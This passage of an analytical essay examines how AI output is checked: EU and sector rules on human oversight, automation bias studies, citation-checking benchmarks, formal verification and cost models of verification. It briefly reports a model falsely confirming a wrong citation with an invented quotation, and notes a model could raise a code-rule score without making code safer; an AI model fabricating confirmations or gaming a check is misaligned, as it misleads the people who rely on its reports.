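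The rules for most high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures that support their learning.

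Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. How much oversight is required depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires people to confirm every result for only one use, which is identifying someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for police, migration and border work. The legislators evidently chose not to extend this requirement to other systems.

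Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no figure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, developers will have to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. The declared figure could give lawyers some of the evidence they lack under Opinion 512, provided it was measured on work like theirs.

*Article 26*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, would require the bank itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already imposed by financial law. None of the three articles is specific to language models. They require oversight and records, but the amount of checking depends on the risk.

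### Medicines, finance and aircraft

A European draft on medicines comes closest to an outright ban on language models. The draft, Annex 22, would add AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. The July 2025 version covers only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It states that language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (quoted in PharmTech, 2026), meaning those that affect matters such as patient safety, for example deciding whether a vial of vaccine passes inspection. A factory could use a language model in less critical work, but qualified staff would have to confirm the output.

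The ban may not last. In February 2026 industry representatives asked regulators to allow language models in critical applications "if supported by a robust risk-based framework", according to minutes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many responses to the public consultation also opposed banning a technology by name. The agency began to reassess the exclusion and scheduled a workshop for the summer of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide last updated on 19 October, still treats the annex as a draft.

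Requiring the same output every time makes a language model easier to test, because last month's test results still hold, but it doesn't make the model accurate. A frozen model could give the same wrong tax threshold on every attempt, and repeated sampling would not detect the error.

In 2011 two US banking supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on managing model risk through testing, known as SR 11-7. It called for banks to validate a model before use, keep monitoring it, and have people independent of its developers challenge it, with more effort for models that matter more. A bank that followed it could validate a credit-scoring model and then use it on thousands of applicants without having a person recalculate each score. The guidance did not mention language models, and its definition of a model, a method that turns data into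 quantitative estimates, fits a credit-scoring model much better than a language model that writes memos.

FINRA, the brokerage regulator, applies its existing rules to AI-written text. Under those rules, a qualified supervisor must approve each retail communication, such as an advertisement, before the firm uses it. But for ordinary correspondence with a few customers, the firm can decide how much to review based on the risk.

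Aviation has the clearest version of this choice. DO-178C, a standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, also dates from 2011 and does not mention language models. It requires a developer to qualify a tool only if the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it can be relied on for that purpose. A team could therefore use a language model to write flight software without qualifying it, provided that the code went through all the usual reviews and tests. To skip those, the team would have to qualify the model, which would be extremely hard for software that keeps an aircraft in the air.

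### Utah's acne prescriptions

A regulator could also reduce checking as evidence builds up. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards, when a patient may already be using the treatment. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample, so most prescriptions never get a doctor's review.

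The number of patients matters less than the number of errors the physician finds among them. If there are none in $n$ cases, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 patients without an error, the AI's true error rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician recognises every error, that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the company doesn't change the AI.

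A weekly sample is a slow way to detect a rise in errors. If the error rate rose to 1% and the physician looked at 20 prescriptions a week, the chance of seeing at least one error would be about 18% in a given week and about 87% over ten weeks. Sampling can eventually show that the AI has got worse, but it doesn't protect a patient whose wrong prescription falls outside the sample.

A regulator might tolerate this if the task were narrow enough. The state could limit the AI to a short list of creams and gels, which would leave out isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. Most mistakes with a cream or gel should be mild and easy to reverse, so in terms of the earlier scoring rule, the penalty for a wrong answer is low.

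The third premise is too strong as a general claim about current rules. It holds for court filings, where a lawyer has to check every citation however reliable the tool has been, and for a few other cases such as biometric matches and retail advertisements. Elsewhere, rules often let the amount of checking depend on risk and evidence, but a person who signs after reading only a sample is still responsible for the rest.

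A bank could reduce its checks in the same stages for a repetitive task where errors do little harm, such as sorting routine customer letters by topic. This would be much harder for the officer's memo. To show that a tool meets the one-in-2,000 error rate that her 20 citations require, she would have to check about 6,000 citations, or 300 memos' worth, without finding a mistake. She would need to check more if errors cluster. The vendor would probably replace the model before she finished.

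## How people and machines check the output

Even an officer who checks 6,000 citations learns less than she hopes if she overlooks errors in the ones she reads. Real checkers do overlook some, and how many depends a good deal on what they are looking for. Suppose her draft memo contains this paragraph about an imaginary rule:

> Rule 12 requires the bank to keep a closed account's records for seven years. The regulator's 2022 guidance confirms on page 14 that the period starts the day the account closes. This account closed on 1 March 2020, so the bank may delete its records on 1 March 2027.

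She has four things to find out, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Does the source exist? She looks for Rule 12 and the guidance on the regulator's website, which takes a minute or two.
2. Does it say this? She opens page 14, which may say that the period starts at the end of the year in which the account closes.
3. Is the conclusion right? Both sources may say what the memo claims, but an amendment may since have raised the period to eight years, or Rule 12 may not cover this type of account.
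4. Is anything missing? Another rule may forbid deletion while the authorities are investigating a customer, and they may be investigating this one. Nothing in the paragraph would lead her to that rule.

A model can also reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), written by two employees of the Canadian bank CIBC, gives the example of a model that correctly advises against a mortgage but cites a ratio limit of 0.7 when the guidelines set it at 0.6. An officer who checked only the outcome would approve the advice. If the bank then reused the reasoning, an applicant with a ratio of 0.65 would get a loan that the guidelines forbid.

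### How often people catch errors

Reading a source closely enough to judge a claim takes time. The two students who checked just over 120 research claims for Fan and colleagues needed about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. That is about five minutes per claim if each student spent ten hours, or half that if ten hours was their combined time. At five minutes each, the officer would need an hour and forty minutes to check 20 citations, though she may be quicker in a field she knows. The students also sometimes disagreed about what a source supported, so even careful reading leaves some doubt.

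The students also treated every claim as something to test, which people may not do when they trust the tool that gave them the answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that the tool didn't flag. The officer would make the first mistake if she accepted the start date because the memo gave a page number for it, and the second if she never thought of the investigation because the draft didn't mention one.

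The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

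*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed a right judgment to a wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong judgment to a right one 29 times. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. Time pressure did not change how often the pathologists switched from a right judgment to a wrong one, but it made the resulting errors larger.

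The order of events may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance. The officer could easily work out a single deletion date herself before reading the memo, but doing the same for everything in a long memo would mean doing the research twice.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they already thought well of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. It also cites a study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell below its usual level when the AI's advice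 was wrong. If the same holds for compliance work, people will defer to the model more on whether a conclusion is right than on whether a source exists, because the conclusion is harder to check.

These experiments may exaggerate the problem for someone like the officer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, but five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their own work. This objection is serious, and the officer has more at stake than most participants because she has to sign. But the objection doesn't easily explain the radiologists' results, since rating mammograms is their job.

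People can also learn caution from bad experiences. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. But checking helps less if they only look up whether a case exists.

### Checking citations by machine

Even checking that a source exists, which should be the easiest check to automate, can give wrong results because no database is complete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) ran an automatic lookup on 40,840 citations that language models had produced. The lookup confirmed 21.7% as real, marked 42.9% as fabricated and could not classify the other 35.4%. The 42.9% was too high at that stage because one database was unavailable, and a missing database can only make real citations look fabricated.

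Liu and colleagues measured how well AI systems find several kinds of bad citation. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, consists of 1,000 passages from appellate briefs, half with planted errors, and 300 model-written statements of what a case decided. They tested the systems on 390 of these 1,300 excerpts. One system was an agent built on GPT-5, which could search CourtListener and the web, read opinions and record which citations it had settled.

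The agent found 84.4% of the errors, a share known as recall. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented content, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. It missed many of these partly because page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

The agent's F1 score was only 55.0%. Here F1 combines recall, $R$, with precision, $P$, which is the share of flags that point to a real error. The two published figures are enough to work out the precision:

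$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.550 \times 0.844}{1.688 - 0.550} \approx 0.41.$$

This matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report, so about six in ten of the agent's flags were false alarms.

The 55.0% F1 in the paper's abstract and the 68.8% given as the best F1 in its conclusion belong to different systems. The higher score is for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Opus 4.8. It flagged much less than the other system and was right more often when it did, but it also missed more errors. The table shows what each system would do with 100 errors, calculated from its precision and recall.

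| System | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 |

Claude Code scores higher because F1 weights missed errors and false alarms equally. GPT-5 is the better choice when a missed error is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true of a court filing, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to check against the source but a missed error can lose a lawyer the case.

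False alarms would be a larger problem in ordinary work. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations contain an error. If only 2% did, and the systems flagged good citations at the same rate as in the benchmark, about one in 25 of GPT-5's flags and one in six of Claude Code's would point to a real error. A reviewer who looks up 24 good citations in a row may well stop taking the flags seriously. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid.

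Gaps in CourtListener, the free database, caused some of the false alarms. It returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test set. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, while the GPT-5 agent flagged 25.0%, apparently because it looked for other evidence before deciding. Access to a commercial database would help, but providers can charge up to $100 per query. The GPT-5 agent also ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. Excerpts typically contain just two citations, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

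GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models miss less. In the test by Liu, Xue and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol missed few unsupported responses but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the supported ones.

### The right case and the wrong page

Better access would not fully solve the problem of page references either. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave the text of the cited page to 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some citations were genuine. In others, Verma had substituted an unrelated case, or kept the right case and changed only the page number.

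The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Some of the altered citations may still have supported the claim by chance, so these figures may be slightly too low. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, but it still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions.

In one example, a passage quoted a court as holding that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma replaced the cited page with one about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 still accepted the citation, stated that the page "explicitly says" something to that effect, and made up a quotation to support this. GPT-5 gave similar false assurances for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. A compliance officer who asks a model to check page 14 of the guidance could therefore get a second hallucination that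 backs up the first.

An ordinary text search would have caught many of these misses. When the passage contained a direct quotation and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the page, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. Verma instead told the models to look for the quoted words and to reject pages that merely covered the same topic. With these instructions, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of the wrong pages on court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of the good citations, up from 11.6%.

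### Recalculating the figures

Some conclusions depend on arithmetic, which a program can redo. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings. The system splits each answer into single claims, sorts them into six types and checks each type differently. If an answer gives a gross margin of 62.4%, the system finds the revenue and costs in the filing's tables and repeats the calculation. The claim passes if revenue is $500 million and costs are $188 million. The system then rewrites the claims that fail and cites the paragraph or table cell that supports each new version.

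On three benchmarks of financial questions, 3.6% to 4.9% of FinGround's claims were contradicted or unsupported, compared with 15.2% to 22.4% for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. However, FinGround's share of correct answers was only 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points higher. A claim can match the filing and still be the wrong answer, for instance if it gives the margin for the wrong year. Checking each claim against a source is therefore a much better test of whether the source supports the claim than of whether the conclusion is right.

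Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts at a financial firm asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings. Twenty of the analysts rated the system at least 4 out of 5 for practical acceptability. The analysts reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed. Just over half of these were calculated figures whose inputs the search step had not fetched. The paper gives the miss rate as 3.8%, but 27 out of 1,847 is about 1.5%, so the 3.8% must be a share of some smaller total that the paper doesn't state. Both rates are minimums, because they count only the misses that an analyst noticed. The researchers treat the pilot as a source of design ideas and don't claim that its rates are precise.

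### Proof, and what it leaves out

All the checkers described so far rely on a language model at some point. In another design, a language model proposes an answer and a deterministic checker decides whether to accept it. The checker is a program that follows fixed rules and always returns the same verdict on the same input. However unreliable the model is, this design works as long as the model eventually produces an answer that passes.

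FORGE, a system by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), does this for safety-critical code. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java, and conventional software translates the code into three formal models, each with its own verifier:

- Dafny checks that every function keeps its contract, a statement of what must be true before and after it runs.
- FDR4 checks that the controller can never get stuck or loop internally forever.
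- Isabelle, a theorem prover, also proves that the controller can't get stuck, by a different method that catches some defects the others miss.

When a check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction that points to the relevant lines of Java, and the language model tries again. The developer never has to read the formal models.

Wei and colleagues tested FORGE on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. All 15 runs ended with code that passed every check. In another 30 runs, the model had one attempt and no feedback from the verifiers, and none of the programs passed. The controllers were only 221 to 618 lines long, and the model had to write in a restricted form of Java that the translation software can handle.

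A proof covers only what someone has specified. FORGE rejects contracts that are trivially true, so a program can't pass just because there was nothing to prove. But the researchers wrote the requirements, between 23 and 81 for each controller, and FORGE derives the contracts from the generated Java. If a requirement gave the wrong stopping distance, the controller could pass all three verifiers and still hit an obstacle. Similarly, a proof that the bank's deletion program always waits exactly five years would be valid but useless.

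*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes the same design for law. A language model would translate statutes into a formal language that extends Catala, a programming language for legislation, and a small checking program would accept or reject the result. Catala has already exposed a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits.

German deadlines are their simplest example. Suppose a letter arrives on Friday 29 January 2027 and gives the bank one month to respond. February 2027 has no 29th, so the period ends on the last day of the month, the 28th. That is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday 1 March. A program can apply these rules without error, and the checker can prove for every possible date that a deadline never falls before the event that starts the period.

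If the model had translated "one month" as "two months", that proof would still hold. Heydari and Leowald call this the specification gap, the difference between the law and its formal version. Someone who knows the law has to compare the two, but only once for each rule instead of once for each memo. The checker also can't settle questions of judgment, such as whether an activity is "economic in nature". The proposal is still theoretical and has not yet been benchmarked against other legal AI.

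### Finding what is missing

Omissions may be more common than false statements. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical notes, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences. The omission rate was 3.45% and the hallucination rate was 1.47%. Neither LePhantomCite nor Verma's test measures omissions, because both start from citations already in the text.

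Formal checking can help where the law prescribes the steps. US courts consider five factors when deciding whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it, and Heydari and Leowald's checker would reject an analysis that skipped one. A bank could likewise require every memo about deletion to state whether the customer is under investigation, which would have caught the omission in the officer's paragraph. These checks cover only the questions that somebody has already thought to list.

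A language model can also review a finished document if told to look for faults. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that Gemini and GPT models, used together as auditors, found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline. They also found substantive errors that human reviewers had missed, such as invalid scoring formulas. When asked only to update a guideline, the models tended to repeat existing errors, including an invalid clinical trial number. A compliance officer might therefore get more from asking a model what is wrong with a memo than from asking it for a better draft.

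### Who decides when to check

A coding agent usually decides when to check its work. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unsafe for car software, because the model that wrote the code is a poor judge of whether that code needs a closer look. Their assistant has separate tools to generate, edit and verify code, and developers can run the verification tool whenever they like.

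Nine developers at the car supplier AUMOVIO used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. When a survey asked which tool they used most, verification got four of the ten selections, while generation and editing got three each. A lead of one selection is very weak evidence, and the researchers did not log use. More interestingly, the developers also ran the verification tool on code that people had written.

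The tool searches for patterns that its designers associate with good or bad code, and its scores can mislead. The best model's C code had 1.22 breaches of the coding rules per function, compared with 2.45 for AUMOVIO's own production code. Zinovyeva and colleagues don't conclude that the model writes safer code. The model adds a protective test to almost every function, while an engineer often leaves it out because another part of the program already guarantees the condition. The tool detects only the missing test. A model could therefore improve its score without making a car safer. The developers seem to have been suspicious, since only one of the nine said the generated code always conformed.

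### Layered systems and "zero hallucination"

Since every check misses something, some companies combine several. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe HALO, a six-layer approach from their company, FlowX.AI. The system answers from approved documents, limits the steps a model can take, checks the output by several methods, abstains when the evidence is weak, records every step and monitors quality over time. They accept that the model will still hallucinate, and use "zero hallucination" to mean that no hallucination reaches the user unnoticed.

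The case for layers rests on multiplication. If two checks each miss a tenth of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, only one error in 100 gets past both. In general, the share that gets past both is

$$m_1 \times m_{2|1},$$

where $m_1$ is the share that the first check misses and $m_{2|1}$ is the share of those that the second also misses. If the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, five in 100 get through. Language models often make the same mistakes, so their misses are rarely unrelated. A human reviewer may not be an independent layer either, because automation bias makes her least careful with the statements that the software has already approved.

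HALO's main example is a fictional insurer, and even there the hallucination rate is 8% after the system corrects itself. Răduță and colleagues also ran a real test of two kinds of check, using 2,700 responses from older models in which people had marked the hallucinations. One check compares names and figures in the response with the source text and doesn't use a language model. Of all the responses, 65.1% had no hallucination. When the researchers simulated withholding the half with the weakest match, the share rose to 76.0% among those left. The table shows what would happen to 100 responses.

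| Response | Delivered | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 38 | 27 |
| At least one hallucination | 12 | 23 |

The check withheld more good responses than bad ones, and about a quarter of the responses it delivered still contained a hallucination. It worked better on text generated from structured records, which is closer to the data extraction it was designed for. A language model used as a judge separated good responses from bad much better, with an AUROC of about 0.85 compared with 0.64 for the check. Averaging the two scores did no better than using the judge alone. The researchers suggest better ways to combine the checks but have not yet tested them. Their evidence supports layered checking as a way to reduce errors, but the error rate remains far above zero.

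A system can always give fewer wrong answers by abstaining more often, but it may then also abstain when a right answer is available. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured this tradeoff using 5,314 passages in which a US court cites a case. The models had to choose the cited case's holding (what it decided) from five options or answer that none fitted. For the 1,670 passages where no option was right, six ordinary language models still chose a holding 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option and writes no text, did so 30% of the time, but it also answered "none" for 26.2% of the passages that did have a right answer.

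Combining two models worked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a cheap decision model agreed, that share fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The officer should accept this trade, since each wrong citation avoided requires only about one extra review.

Further reductions required much more human review. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less. A 2% error rate would still be 40 times what the officer's 20-citation memo allows.

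## When checking cancels the time saved

Having a person review doubtful passages lowers the error rate but uses up some of the time the model saved. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a way to calculate whether any saving remains. It models a worker who can either do a task herself or give it to an AI system, check the result and redo the task if she finds an error.

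- $C_w$ is the number of hours she needs to do the task herself.
- $C_a$ is the number of hours she needs to use the model.
- $C_v$ is the verification cost, here the hours she spends checking.
- $p$ is the chance that the model's output is right.
- $\varphi$ is the detection probability, the chance that her check catches an error that is present.

Using the model saves working time if

$$C_a + C_v + (1-p)\,\varphi\,C_w \;<\; C_w.$$

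The third term is the expected time spent starting again. The output is wrong with probability $1-p$, she notices the error with probability $\varphi$, and she then spends $C_w$ hours on the task.

Suppose the compliance officer's memo would take her 10 hours by hand. Using the model takes half an hour, and checking its draft takes four hours. The draft is right 90% of the time, her check catches 95% of errors, and when she finds one she writes the memo by hand. On average she spends 0.5 + 4 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 10 = 5.45 hours, which saves her 4.55 hours.

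Her check still misses one error in twenty. If a missed error costs $H$ hours, including the time to repair the damage and the equivalent of any fine, then

$$\text{net gain} = C_w - C_a - C_v - (1-p)\,\varphi\,C_w - (1-p)(1-\varphi)\,H.$$

Huang and colleagues' model also includes this harm, because it subtracts a loss whenever the task fails. Their version of the harm reduces to the last term above if the officer never makes mistakes when she works by hand.

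In the example, the chance that an error remains after checking is 0.1 × 0.05, or one memo in 200. The time saved is lost if such an error wastes more than 4.55/0.005 = 910 hours, about 23 weeks of full-time work. A cancelled trial could easily waste that much time. If checking takes nine hours instead of four, the whole memo takes 10.45 hours, and she loses time even if she catches every error.

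### Which number matters most

The table changes one number at a time. The last column gives the cost of a missed error at which the saving disappears.

| Change | Hours with the model | Hours saved | Break-even cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45 | 4.55 | 910 hours |
| The model takes no time to use | 4.95 | 5.05 | 1,010 hours |
| The draft is right 98% of the time | 4.69 | 5.31 | 5,310 hours |
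| The draft is right 50% of the time | 9.25 | 0.75 | 30 hours |
| The check catches only 50% of errors | 5.00 | 5.00 | 100 hours |
| Checking takes 2 hours | 3.45 | 6.55 | 1,310 hours |
| Checking takes 9 hours | 10.45 | −0.45 | none |

The time spent checking usually has the largest effect on total working time. Even a perfect model would save the officer only another 0.95 hours if she still spent four hours checking its output. Accuracy and error detection matter more when a missed error is very expensive.

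A careless check appears to save more time than a good one, because the officer finds fewer errors and redoes fewer memos. A bank that recorded only hours worked would therefore rate careless checkers as more productive than careful ones.

The 50% row is more plausible than it looks because a memo contains many citations, any of which could be wrong. But one wrong citation doesn't require rewriting the whole memo, and Huang and colleagues also consider partial corrections. If fixing the draft takes one hour instead of ten, the saving at 50% accuracy rises from 0.75 hours to about five.

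In the table, checking time and detection rate are also independent, although a longer check catches more errors. Huang and colleagues assume diminishing returns and often use the curve $\varphi = 1 - e^{-\alpha s}$, where $s$ is the checking effort and $\alpha$ is the checker's skill. If four hours catch 95% of errors, two hours catch 78% and six hours catch 99%. When a missed error results in 910 lost hours, the officer should check for about 5.6 hours, and she still saves an hour and a half. If the loss exceeds about 2,900 hours, no amount of checking makes the model worth using.

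That curve assumes that enough reading will find every error. If the officer has to redo the research to find what the memo left out, $C_v$ is close to $C_w$ and the saving is gone.

Huang and colleagues also apply their model to one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. The AI cut the average time per case by about a third, but the share of cases the clinician got entirely right fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. On these figures, the AI was worth using only if a wrong diagnosis did less harm than losing about six times the time it takes to assess a case, which is implausible in medicine. The fitted detection probability was just 9.3%. However, the clinician got only two fewer cases right with AI (15 instead of 17), and the detection figure depends on a single case. Huang and colleagues present the example only to show how to apply the model.

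### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj uses a simpler sum, in which the net value of AI is the efficiency gain minus the verification cost. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, a commentary that quotes his paper at length, gives his definition of verification cost as the cost of manually checking outputs for "accuracy, completeness, relevance, etc." His argument has four premises:

1. Models learn patterns in their training data and not the facts behind them, so any output may be false.
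2. Users can't see how a model reached its answer.
3. Lawyers must stand by what they produce, so they have to verify it.
4. The more important the output, the more important it is to verify. Automated checks don't remove the cost, because they may have the same flaws.

Therefore an increase in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater verification cost, and little net value remains.

The evidence on error rates supports the claim that any output may be false, and courts require lawyers to verify what they file. But the lack of transparency matters less than Yuvaraj suggests, because a lawyer can look up a case without knowing how the model found it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more generally that people can safely use a system they don't understand, provided they can verify what it produced.

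The argument is weakest where it claims that greater efficiency brings a correspondingly greater burden of verification. Yuvaraj's explanation is that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients. But the time the officer needs for checking depends on what the memo contains and how sure she has to be. Neither changes when a model writes the memo in five minutes instead of thirty. Important work does need more checking, but it also usually takes longer to do by hand, so the time saved rises along with the time spent checking.

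The paradox still holds in a weaker form. If the officer keeps checking as thoroughly as before, she can't save more than $C_w - C_v$, or six hours in the example, however fast and accurate the model becomes.

How much time that leaves depends on how long each check takes. Above the Law gives a hypothetical case in which a model replaces ten hours of legal research with an answer containing 25 citations, and guesses that checking them could take eight hours or more, or at least 19 minutes per citation. With the officer's other figures, the model stops saving time at about 20.5 minutes per citation, so the paradox would nearly hold. At five minutes, which may be how long Fan's students spent on each research claim, checking would take about two hours and the model would save more than six. Because the eight hours are a guess and five minutes may be too short for a difficult opinion, Slaw's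 complaint that Yuvaraj offers no time-and-motion analysis is a serious one.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) derives a related limit for large tasks. Liang divides a task into many small decisions and assumes that a fixed share of them are new to the model, so the user has to specify what they want for those decisions. The user also has to split up the task, inspect the output and correct errors. All of this work grows in proportion to the task, so a memo twice as long takes twice as much human effort, however good the model is.

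In Liang's simulations, a more capable model that corrected most of its own errors cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but total effort still grew in proportion to the task's size. Liang concedes that this result follows largely from the assumptions, which already make each part of the effort proportional to size. A compliance officer would still welcome cutting her effort by more than half, even if long memos took longer than short ones.

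Liang is too pessimistic about the value of reliability. Suppose each stretch of work between checks must have at least an 80% chance of being free of errors. A person can then check every 22 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and every 223 steps if each is 99.9% reliable. Liang's own formula therefore gives about a tenfold reduction in checks for a tenfold reduction in errors, not the merely logarithmic one Liang describes. If a program can check the output, human inspection also no longer has to grow with the output's length, though somebody still has to specify what the program should accept.

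### Easy tasks, cheap checks and junior lawyers

One reply to Yuvaraj is that the gains from AI differ by task. Leigh Vickery, who works for a legal services company, accepts in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that checking takes a lot of effort for core legal work, but says it takes little for low-stakes tasks. Yuvaraj also allows that AI can be useful in some contexts.

Suppose the officer needs an hour to write up the minutes of a meeting. Using the model takes three minutes, and checking the draft takes nine because she remembers what people said. If the draft is right 80% of the time and she catches 90% of errors, she spends about 23 minutes on average and saves 37. The minutes go out with an error four times as often as the memo does. But a missed error would have to do harm equal to 31 hours of work to cancel the saving, and few mistakes in meeting minutes do nearly that much. The reply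 therefore refutes the general claim that AI has no net value, but leaves open whether it has any for a legal memo.

Another reply is that checking can take far less time than producing, which is true when the officer can confirm an answer without repeating the work. Catalini and colleagues give protein folding and mathematical proofs as examples. For law, the checking program that Heydari and Leowald propose would reduce verification time to almost zero and catch nearly all the errors it covers. If somebody spent 40 hours translating a set of deadline rules for the program and the bank used them in 400 memos, the translation would add six minutes per memo.

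Someone would still need to read the rest of the memo, and some checks take longer than they would for human work. A lawyer who commented on Slaw's article points out that people using established research methods find real cases and rarely end up searching for an invented one.

Slaw also argues that AI creates no new obligation, because lawyers already verify the work of junior colleagues. If a partner would spend the same four hours checking a junior's memo, and corrections would take as long, checking doesn't reduce the time saved by using the model. Half an hour with the model replaces ten hours of the junior's time, and that saving would remain even if both memos each took nine hours to check.

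But a partner probably checks a junior's memo less closely than she would need to check a model's, because she relies on the junior having opened the cases and can ask about them. Slaw's claim that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on also suggests that the usual check is light. Suppose she spends one hour on the junior's memo and four on the model's, and her time costs three times as much as the junior's. Measured in junior hours, the junior's memo costs 10 + 3 = 13 and the model's costs (0.5 + 4) × 3 = 13.5, before corrections. With the model, the firm works 6.5 fewer hours but pays slightly more.

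The simple formula assumes that work done by hand is always right, so it understates the force of Slaw's reminder that people make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues' full model includes the worker's own error rate. If the officer's memos are wrong 1% of the time, using the language model and checking its draft would lower the rate to about 0.6%, so reducing errors becomes a reason to use it. This holds whenever her own error rate is above about 0.55%. However, the comparison favors the language model, because its draft gets a four-hour check and hers gets none.

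### Checking a sample

Better models make the draft right more often, but this saves little while the officer checks everything. To gain much more, she has to check less. Suppose she has many similar outputs and checks a share $q$ of them. The average cost of each output, including expected harm, is

$$C_a + q\,\bigl[C_v + (1-p)\,\varphi\,C_w\bigr] + (1-p)(1-q\varphi)\,H.$$

Checking one more output is worthwhile if

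$$(1-p)\,\varphi\,(H - C_w) > C_v.$$

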